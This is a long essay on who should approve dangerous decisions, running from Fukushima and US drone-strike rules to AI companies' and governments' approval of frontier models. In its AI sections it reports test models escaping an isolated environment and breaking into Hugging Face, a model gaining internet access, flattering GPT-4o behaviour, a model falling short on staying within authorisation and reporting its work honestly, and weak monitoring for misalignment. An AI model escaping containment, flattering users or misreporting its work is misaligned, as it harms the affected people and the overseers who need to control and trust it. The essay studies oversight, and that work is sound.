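Yoshida considered the water the most important protection against a worse accident. According to The Japan Times' *Disregard Tepco order boss told plant workers* (2011), he told his workers to ignore the order he was about to give, then ordered them to stop pumping. They kept pumping, and TEPCO's executives did not find out until late May.

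Yoshida was probably right to continue the injection. The president and the minister had already agreed to it, nobody had offered a technical reason to stop, and halting the cooling of an overheating reactor is itself dangerous. (Later analyses suggest that the core had already melted and that much of the water never reached it, so his choice may have mattered less than people thought at the time.) But his deception left headquarters and the government managing a nuclear disaster with false information about what was going into the reactor. A superintendent with worse judgement could have felt just as sure. If TEPCO had agreed in advance that the superintendent decides on emergency cooling, Yoshida could have openly refused to stop.

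### Who may order a strike

The United States has written rules for delegating a much more contentious decision in advance. Since 2002 it has used drones and commandos to kill suspected terrorists in countries where it was not openly at war, such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. A target may be in view for only a few minutes, while the officials who weigh the wider consequences are in Washington. Successive presidents have moved the authority to approve these operations up and down the chain of command.

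According to a leaked military study described in CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*, a strike in Yemen or Somalia in 2011 and 2012 needed approval from seven decision-makers, including the president, and any one of them could stop it. President Obama replaced this with formal rules in May 2013, under pressure from human rights groups over civilian deaths. Under the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), he approved a plan for each set of operations. The head of the agency carrying out the strike could then approve a named target if the other department heads all agreed and the president had been told. If they disagreed, or the target was American, the president decided.

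The 2013 rules also required the agency to go to the president when a brief opportunity arose that did not fit the approved plan. A carrier crew under pressure instead passes authority down. The 2013 procedure depended on someone being able to reach the president in time.

President Trump's first administration moved decisions about strikes to lower levels. The White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) said the spread of Islamic State and al-Qaeda called for empowering the agencies. They could now propose "operating principles" for a whole campaign, stating its expected tempo, its duration and how far down they would delegate approval of each strike. Commanders in the field made decisions within those principles, but the president still had to approve any new group as a target.

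President Biden suspended these rules on his first day in office in 2021 and required White House approval until he issued his own in October 2022. The White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* required the president to approve a plan for each country and each named target, to make sure strikes were lawful and fitted American values and wider security interests. Commanders could still defend people under attack without asking first.

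President Trump rescinded the 2022 rules and restored the 2017 rules on 30 January 2025, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). An official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) said military leaders thought the Biden White House was too involved, which made them slow to hit targets that could move.

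| Rules | Who approved | Certainty that no civilian would be harmed | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | President for plans; agency heads for named targets if all agreed | Near certainty | 48 hours |
| 2017 | President for new groups; commanders within approved principles | Near certainty, with exceptions | 14 days after an operation or campaign |
| 2022 | President for country plans and named targets | Near certainty, unless the president approved an exception | 48 hours |
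| 2025 | As in 2017 | As in 2017 | As in 2017 |

Biden's officials found that the principles for certain countries had often made an exception for adult men, accepting "reasonable certainty" instead of the "near certainty" required for women and children, according to Gulf News' *Trump's secret rules for drone strikes outside war zones disclosed*. The published texts do not quantify either phrase, so two commanders could apply the same rule and take very different risks.

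The complaint about delay is reasonable, but the opportunities lost by waiting have to be weighed against the mistakes that asking prevents. Suppose an officer wants to act on 100 occasions. The officer is right on 80 of them, gaining 5 units each time, and wrong on the other 20, losing *L* units each time. A superior would catch half of the mistakes, but 30% of the occasions, good and bad alike, pass while the officer waits for an answer. Acting at once yields 400 − 20*L*, and asking first yields 0.7 × (400 − 10*L*). Asking is better once *L* exceeds about 9, which is less than twice the gain from a correct decision. Even if 80% of the occasions pass during the wait, asking is better once *L* exceeds about 18.

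Delay alone is a weak argument for delegating when a mistake kills bystanders and a missed target may turn up again next month. The argument is much stronger at a damaged reactor, where waiting can cause the disaster. The case for requiring approval also depends on the superior catching mistakes, and a president who sees only a summary may catch very few.

### What happened to civilians

The most careful statistical study is *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021), which uses casualty estimates from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism to test whether the near-certainty standard saved lives in Pakistan. It compares strikes before and after July 2011, because officials told the researchers that the government had begun applying the standard about two years before Obama announced it. The 263 strikes before that date killed about 607 civilians, or 2.3 per strike. The 167 strikes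 after it killed about 90, or 0.5 per strike, so fewer strikes cannot explain the whole drop in deaths. The study estimates that the standard prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month.

That estimate is less reliable than it looks. The study uses July 2011 as its cutoff partly because the casualty data changed sharply around then, which makes it easier to find a large effect. With a longer period on either side, the estimate fell to about nine deaths a month, and the most cautious test could not rule out chance (*p* = 0.14). American relations with Pakistan had also collapsed after the raid that killed Osama bin Laden that May, which may have changed which targets the United States chose. The study also tests how sure officials had to be, not who signed, and a president could demand near certainty while leaving commanders to apply it.

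In Somalia, the number of strikes changed too much for a simple comparison of civilian deaths. The United States carried out 10 strikes there in 2024 and 124 in 2025, according to Sampson (2026), in *US carried out nearly 50 strikes in Somalia so far this year*. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) counts at least 104 more by the start of December 2026. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) reports that a spokeswoman for US Africa Command linked the increase to the looser rules. The White House also wanted a more aggressive campaign, and commanders began to hit lower-level fighters as well as leaders. Twelve times as many strikes would probably kill more civilians even if commanders took the same care over each one. To judge the delegation, we would need the number of civilian deaths per strike against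 similar targets, but the command stopped publishing casualty estimates in spring 2025.

Changes in where strikes take place cause a similar problem. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports an analysis by Arab journalists which found that American strikes killed 2.3 civilians for every combatant in the first months of Trump's second term, the highest ratio under any president it covered. The figure is weak evidence about letting commanders decide, because much of the bombing in those months was a campaign against the Houthis in Yemen that the president himself had ordered.

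Responsibility for civilian deaths can be hard to establish even in a single incident. A Guardian investigation, republished in elDiarioAR's *Asesinados al volver del colegio*, found that American strikes on the Somali town of Jamaame killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children, on 15 November 2025. AFRICOM confirms that it struck the area that day and the day before, but says the evidence does not show that its strikes probably caused the deaths. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* (2026) notes that there was also ground fighting in the area.

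A better-documented strike shows that people close to the evidence can still misread it. In April 2018, under the 2017 rules, a task force in Somalia watched a pickup truck on live video and killed a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter, having mistaken them for a man. The people who decided had the best view available to anyone in the government. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that the military's inquiry found the task force had followed its procedures. A more senior approver would have helped only by asking something the procedure did not require, such as how the task force knew that every passenger was a man.

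A decision at the top does not guarantee restraint either. Since September 2025 the president has ordered strikes on boats that his administration says carry drugs. The strikes had killed at least 240 people by November 2026, according to *Hegseth calls boat strikes ‘lawful’ and 'successful' after calls for impeachment* (Roza, 2026).

### Nuclear weapons

With nuclear weapons, waiting and delegating can both be catastrophic. If only the president can order their use, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing the president first. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower secretly authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach him. But giving more people that authority increases the risk that one of them could start a nuclear war by mistake. If twenty commanders each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the combined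 chance would be about 2% a year and 55% over forty years.

Loosening the coupling, as Perrow advises, works better here than any choice of who decides. A country whose missile submarines can survive a first strike does not have to fire within minutes, so it has less need to delegate. Even so, each new British prime minister writes a letter to the commander of every missile submarine, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the state. The letters stay sealed in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office.

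### Writing the delegation

An advance delegation should state what the delegate may do, where, against what and by what means. The delegate must be able to check these limits in the time available. A minimum period of observation or a ban on striking occupied buildings would meet this requirement, but "near certainty" does not. The rules also have to be short enough to use, because a base commander who has to reconcile several documents while a drone approaches will either fail to act or guess. In December 2025 the Pentagon replaced about ten memoranda on drones over its American bases with one, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*.

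Some facts should end the delegate's authority and return the decision to a superior. The 2013 strike rules did this when department heads disagreed. Such a condition could have mattered on 2 September 2025, when the first boat strike left survivors and Admiral Frank Bradley ordered a second strike that killed them. Castanet's *Hegseth cites 'fog of war' in defending follow-on strike* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had authorised the operation, said he "didn't stick around" after the first strike and that the admiral had complete authority. The White House calls the second strike lawful, but Cebu Daily News' *US admiral ordered 2nd strike on alleged drug boat* points out that, according to the Pentagon's own manual, orders to fire on shipwrecked people would be clearly illegal. Once there were people in the water beside a burning wreck, the decision was no longer the one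 Hegseth had approved. A written condition could have returned it to him, if he or a named deputy had still been available.

The document should also specify what the delegate should do if nobody answers. Usually that should be the action easiest to undo, such as holding fire and continuing to watch. Where inaction is the greater danger, as at Fukushima, the document should list the protective steps the delegate may take alone and who, if anyone, can countermand them. The Pentagon's requirement for senior review of autonomous weapons addresses an extreme version of this problem, since there may be nobody to consult when a weapon selects its own targets.

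Every delegation needs a fixed expiry date. Under the 2022 rules, the president's approval of a named target lasted until officials completed the next annual review. That is better than an open-ended approval, but a late review would extend the approval, much as the Office of Personnel Management's expired authorisations stayed in use. If the authority lapses on a set day, the people who want to keep it lose it when the review is late.

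Someone outside the delegate's chain of command should then review how the delegate used the authority. The strike rules required prompt reports, but the agency that carried out the strike wrote them. Reviewers should also look at a random sample of uneventful cases, because disasters are too rare to provide enough feedback. They should judge each decision by what the delegate could have known at the time. People also need to be able to admit going beyond their instructions. Yoshida told TEPCO the truth only when international inspectors were about to question him, according to *Nuke plant manager ignores bosses, pumps in seawater after order to halt*, and the company reprimanded him.

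The review should also check whether there was too little time to ask. For each use of the delegated authority, the reviewers can record how long the opportunity lasted and how long it would have taken to reach the approver. If there was enough time to ask in most cases, the approver should stop delegating the decision.

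## Approving a dangerous AI model inside the company that built it

A company that has trained a new AI model can usually keep it switched off for weeks while people argue about it, whereas a drone crew may have only minutes to decide. The main difficulty is judging the evidence, because nobody has long experience of the dangers. The strongest models may be able to help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-protected computers. They may also act against their developers' wishes, which researchers call *misalignment*. The company's own staff do most of the testing. Its executives, who often own part of the company, make the first decision about whether to go ahead, though governments now intervene in some releases.

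### Two signatures at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) into effect in July. Under the policy, the company publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months. The report covers every publicly available model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft report. Colleagues look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The two decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company may do with its models. They then send their decision, the report and the staff's comments to the board and to the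 Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect most of the board and may not directly own shares in the company.

Sending the comments along with the report is a good rule, because directors can read the objections themselves. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle manager who approved the Challenger launch, had no chance to read the objections to it. At least 200 employees also receive the full report, so one of them might notice if an executive left out an awkward result. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a complaint about the scaling officer must also reach a member of the board.

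But both of the people who decide may have a large stake in the decision. Amodei co-founded Anthropic with Jared Kaplan, whom the company named scaling officer in 2024. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. The board and the trust normally learn of a decision only after the two have made it, so a worried director can't block it by withholding consent and has to get it reversed.

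The policy makes one exception, for decisions to go ahead that rest largely on *marginal risk*, the argument that a model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. In that case, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Suppose AI companies together face a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each new release raises that chance by a tenth of its current level. Every company can truthfully say that its own release makes little difference, yet after ten releases the chance is 2.6%. Since any developer can use this argument at any time, it makes sense to require approval from people with less to gain. However, the policy does not specify who judges whether marginal risk plays a major role. The chief executive and the scaling officer give the report its final approval, so in practice they may be the ones who decide.

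They can also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. (It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of everyone else and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained.)

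Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted report on a model that can automate AI research. One sign of such a model is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Under the July revision, that sign is absent if AI tools are dramatically speeding up research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady. Anthropic reasons that steady progress may well stay steady, and that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. That is reasonable, but the two people who approve the report also propose the definition that triggers its outside review. Boeing had a similar advantage when it rated its own flight-control software on the 737 MAX, although Anthropic at least needs its board's approval.

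### Advisers and a chief executive at OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a single approver. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test each new frontier model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from several parts of the company. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards.

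At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. A board committee oversees these decisions and can reverse them. Under terms OpenAI agreed to in 2025 with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

This arrangement separates the assessors from the approver more clearly than Anthropic's does, but the advisers are still managers. Under the framework, their recommendations should be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk. But weighing disruption against safety is the approver's job. If an adviser softens a recommendation to avoid delay, the chief executive can't know what the adviser would otherwise have recommended. Bob Lund was in much the same position at Thiokol when his boss told him to put on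 his management hat.

OpenAI sets stricter conditions than Anthropic for using the marginal-risk argument, but it does not require anyone more senior to agree that it has met them. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

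A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets Californian and European law. It covers harms starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework covers those that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It also commits OpenAI to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. If the company checks those conditions regularly, the checks would partly serve the purpose of an expiry date. The Osprey programme had no continuing check on its unresolved hazards.

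The board committee's power depends on hearing about a release in time and being able to act against the chief executive. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. In November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. That dispute was not about a particular release, and the committee's powers are clearer now. But it showed that directors may be unable to enforce a decision against a chief executive even when they have the formal authority to make it.

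In 2026 a model reached *Critical*, the top danger level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for the first time. The 2025 version of the framework requires the company to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. It also says that OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches that level. In August, OpenAI said that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and that the company was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical, and the company released the model that month with stronger safeguards.

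OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by early December. It did take its threshold seriously enough to pause training, which is expensive. But it had to decide which safeguards would be adequate while the lack of them was delaying an important product, which is when a company has the most reason to accept weaker ones.

Google DeepMind relies more on internal bodies than on a named official. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets danger thresholds called critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before the model's general release. A committee can catch one member's mistake or resist one member's ambition, but it lacks the single accountable person NASA requires.

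### Dangerous before release

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during testing and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. One of them was an unreleased research model, so requiring approval before release could not have prevented the harm. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared the incident to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't on board.

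In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues warned about *internal deployment*, in which a developer's own staff use its model. Long before a company releases its best models to the public, it may use them to help build the next ones, with much less outside scrutiny. A misaligned model could then influence its successors, or a few people could gain a great deal of power without anyone noticing. Stix and colleagues proposed oversight bodies within the company, rules on who may use an internal model and for what, and disclosure of key facts to selected outsiders such as governments.

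By November 2026 OpenAI had adopted part of this approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and *external deployment*, meaning release to outside users. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage. The table compares OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's.

| Stage | What the model can reach at OpenAI | Who decides at OpenAI | Who decides at Anthropic |
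|---|---|---|---|
| Training and research | Isolated machines without live internet | Safety review before the model moves on; at the Critical level, development halts until adequate safeguards exist | Chief executive and scaling officer, on the basis of the Risk Report |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code | Safety review, which the advisory group may join; for big advances in capability, the full process used for releases | Scaling officer approves relevant decisions; public analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk |
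| External deployment | Outside users and their systems | Advisory group recommends, chief executive decides, board committee can halt | Scaling officer approves relevant decisions; public analysis for a significantly more capable model |

Safety paperwork for training is still new. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and reward). It describes full safety cases, like those for oil platforms, as something to work towards.

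The step from research to staff use may deserve the most senior approval of the three. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary from 日本時事新聞, reports that OpenAI calls this step a major change in risk because the model's actions can directly affect the company's systems. According to Transformer, Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's code. A model that could quietly alter the code for an experiment could also corrupt the evidence that later approvals rely on. OpenAI's advisory group "may" review a move between stages but is not required to. Anthropic can publish its analysis of a more dangerous internal model up to 30 days after recognising the danger, and by then staff may have used the model for weeks.

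Requiring the same evidence for staff use as for release would be circular, because staff use supplies some of the evidence for release. OpenAI watches how a model behaves in real work before deciding whether to sell it. A company can avoid this problem by starting with few users and giving the model little access. The chief executive should have to approve any use in which a model can change the company's own code or computing systems, and the board should hear about it beforehand. Anthropic's next Risk Report must discuss whether earlier internal decisions still look reasonable. That review can help the company learn, but it comes too late to prevent a bad decision.

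Outsiders have also begun to examine AI use inside these companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it carried out this pilot with the companies' cooperation.

Stopping a model is easier to delegate than approving it. On 20 September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, automatic monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but no one stopped the job for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October. Its monitoring system now halts a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, and a central control can cut off a model's output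 within 35 seconds of an order. An automatic halt goes further than letting the most junior person on shift stop a job. It suits this case because pausing training for an hour does little harm, and whoever is on duty may hesitate.

### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and finished about a day after that.

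OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings during training, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Before the launch, the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and the testers had not named it as the problem. The company launched the update on the strength of the good results despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

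The user trial was much weaker evidence than it seemed. People tend to like a model that flatters them, so a good result was likely whether or not the update had this fault. That result should not change anyone's mind about whether the fault was there, however many users took part.

The testers' unease was vague but informative. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 25% chance of being faulty, up from 10%. Suppose also that releasing a faulty update does 10 units of harm, and delaying release for a week of further checks does 2. If the checks would find any fault, they prevent 1 unit of harm on average for an ordinary update, which is too little to justify the delay, but 2.5 units when the testers are uneasy, which is enough. A feeling that something is wrong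 can therefore justify a delay even when it is far too weak a reason to abandon the update.

Roger Boisjoly had the same difficulty on the night before the Challenger launch, when people asked him to quantify his concern and he couldn't. OpenAI's remedy was to let behavioural problems block a launch even if the measurements look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also promised to give more weight to interactive testing and to have someone explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch.

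In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in how it reported its work to users. The decision suggests that OpenAI had learned something since GPT-4o, but it was also easier to make, because the company had just released another Astra model and was under heavy public scrutiny after the summer's incidents. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but that the bar for shipping to users is "extremely high".

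### What METR could and could not confirm

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 covers the company's models as of 15 July. Only staff could use its most capable model at the time. The company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR reviewed that part of the report, with access to material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and published its findings on 20 October.

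METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The withheld examples made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

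For the next decision, an approver most needs to know why the current model's risk is low. If the safeguards work, the company has some reason to expect them to work on a slightly stronger model, but if the risk is low because the model is too weak to do much damage, that conclusion may not hold for the next model. Each Risk Report should therefore state how much of the claimed safety would remain if the model were considerably more capable.

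METR's doubt about the methods is even more serious. In the release example, an approver could safely act on the absence of a warning only when the test caught most unsafe systems. If nobody knows whether Anthropic's tests would catch a misaligned model, a clean result is only weak evidence that a model is aligned. One way to find out is to deliberately train some models to misbehave and see whether the assessors can identify them without being told which they are. Even this shows only that the assessors can catch the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought to build in.

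In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It did not rely on that judgement alone, and published a separate report on the risk of sabotage. This was a sensible response to an uncertain threshold, because the company did the extra work without first needing proof that the model had crossed it.

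METR's review came more than three months after the date the report described. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, which the report did not cover. METR (2026) had also commented after the event, in May, on the February report's section on automated research, and it expected Anthropic to amend the public version in response. Such reviews can improve the next decision, but they cannot inform an approval already given. Under the policy, outside reviewers may receive a report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and they have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have these reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report. Anthropic should require this for any model much stronger than its predecessors.

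### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out.

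The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. All three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

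The public evidence does not show who is right. An AI company has good reason to control sensitive information, because details of how a model got past its safeguards could help an attacker. The researchers could have broken a legitimate rule while trying to do their jobs well, and a company could enforce such a rule more strictly against people who bring bad news.

Colleagues can become more careful about what they say without knowing which account is true. If warnings must pass through two managers, and fear lowers the share each passes on from 80% to 60%, the share that reaches the approver falls from 64% to 36%. OpenAI could limit this effect by telling staff in writing, before an investigation starts, what they may share with an outside assessor and whom to ask when they are unsure. The board's safety committee should also examine the evidence before the company dismisses anyone whose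 job is to assess its risks. OpenAI already lets any employee propose disclosing a safety incident, but the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are company leaders, settles any disagreement.

In September, before the dismissals, Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems as each assessment requires, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

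The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this is well short of an employee's access. The projects are short, the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and they can talk only to certain people. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers when the company has declined to confirm something. OpenAI says it is balancing deep access against security and confidentiality. The three dismissed researchers think the agreements are a retreat from Altman's promise and make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to.

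### Whether the chief executive should decide alone

The chief executive can override even a good recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI until early 2024, objected to this basic arrangement in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), an essay on the online forum LessWrong. He argued that people making decisions that could endanger everyone should seek authority as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow. A chief executive who takes such a risk with only the company's permission is deciding for people who never gave him that authority.

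A commenter on the essay argued that broad audiences judge such questions poorly. Few voters or politicians could tell whether a test for misalignment works, and they might ban something harmless or approve something dangerous. That is a strong reason not to hold a vote on the test results, but a much weaker reason to keep the public's representatives from deciding how large a chance of catastrophe is worth accepting for a given benefit. A chief executive has no special expertise in that question and has a stake in one answer.

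Another reply was that informing outsiders matters more than sharing authority with them. METR's review gives this some support. METR could not block anything, but it told the public that Anthropic's conclusion rested more on the models' limits than on the safeguards. Extra approvers who had read only the public version would have rated the monitoring more highly than METR did after seeing the withheld examples. Information can also reach many people, including employees, journalists and legislators, some of whom have power of their own.

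But informing outsiders takes time to work. Outsiders learned of GPT-4o's flattery within days, and OpenAI could withdraw the update because the harm built up gradually and the model ran on the company's own computers. If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, or copies itself somewhere its developer cannot reach, outsiders can only explain afterwards what went wrong. For harms like these, someone other than the chief executive needs the power to refuse approval beforehand.

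The board committee at OpenAI and the trust at Anthropic are the obvious candidates to approve a dangerous model. They are small enough to study the evidence, they can see secret material, and their members can have less money at stake than the executives do. They are narrower than what Saunders wanted, since the public does not choose them, but they could do more than they do now. If OpenAI's chief executive wants to go ahead against the advisory group's recommendation, the committee should hear from the advisers in person before the release. If Anthropic's scaling officer and chief executive disagree, or if staff comments dispute the report's main conclusion, the board and the trust should have to approve the decision before the company acts. Overrides should be rare enough that these steps cause little delay.

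## Approving a dangerous AI model from outside the company

OpenAI's board committee and Anthropic's trust could do more to stop a dangerous release, but both belong to the companies they would be refusing. An outside approver could be a government agency, a court, an industry body or an independent board. A government loses no sales when a release is delayed, and it answers to voters, so it has a better claim than any executive to decide how much danger the public should accept. It may also have secret intelligence, such as which computer networks foreign spies are trying to enter.

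An outside approver usually knows less about the model than the company does. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. The US government's main testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes CAISI as underfunded, without a confirmed director and without authority to restrict a model. In the release example, relying on a test made sense only if it caught at least about 60% of unsafe systems. A regulator with little time to test a model may not catch that many, and would do better to check the company's tests than to rely on its own.

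Governments can also have a stake in the decision. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the administration retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist. In June the same administration had to judge whether Anthropic's newest models were too dangerous to sell.

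### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber abilities and after consulting the National Cyber Director and several other officials. The developer of a covered model can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can help the government pick those partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, so it gives nobody the power to refuse a model's release.

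The NSA probably knows more than any company about how foreign states attack computers. But it also breaks into foreign computers, so it has reasons unrelated to safety to want early access to a model that finds unknown software flaws. The tests also cover only cyber abilities, so they would not cover a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes its contents, citing people briefed on White House meetings about it. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Various officials carry out the review instead of one office. During the review, the developer limits which employees can use the model and keeps detailed logs of who does. Those limits would reduce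 the dangers of internal deployment, but officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, when staff may already have been using them for months.

Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt from the review. This is a strange exemption for a safety review, because nobody can recall the copies after release, so an approver could prevent harm only in the weeks before it. The best defence of the exemption is that the strongest open models are some months behind the leading closed ones and are Chinese, so an American review would not cover them anyway. But the exemption would still let through an American open model as capable as the best closed ones.

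In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework's text was still secret. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. Some technical details of the tests have to stay secret, because developers could otherwise train models to pass the tests. Publishing who decides, what they must consider and how long they have would not create that risk.

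### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations to use in defending computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, forbidding any foreign national to access either model without a licence. The ban also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

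Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain which military uses he had in mind. The regulation he cited concerns users from particular countries, but his ban covered all foreigners. The essay also questions whether the department had the legal power to impose the ban, because someone who types a question into Fable never receives the model. Just Security reported that the government did not publish the order or its reasons. Reuters saw the letter and described it on 15 June, and Bloomberg printed it the next day.

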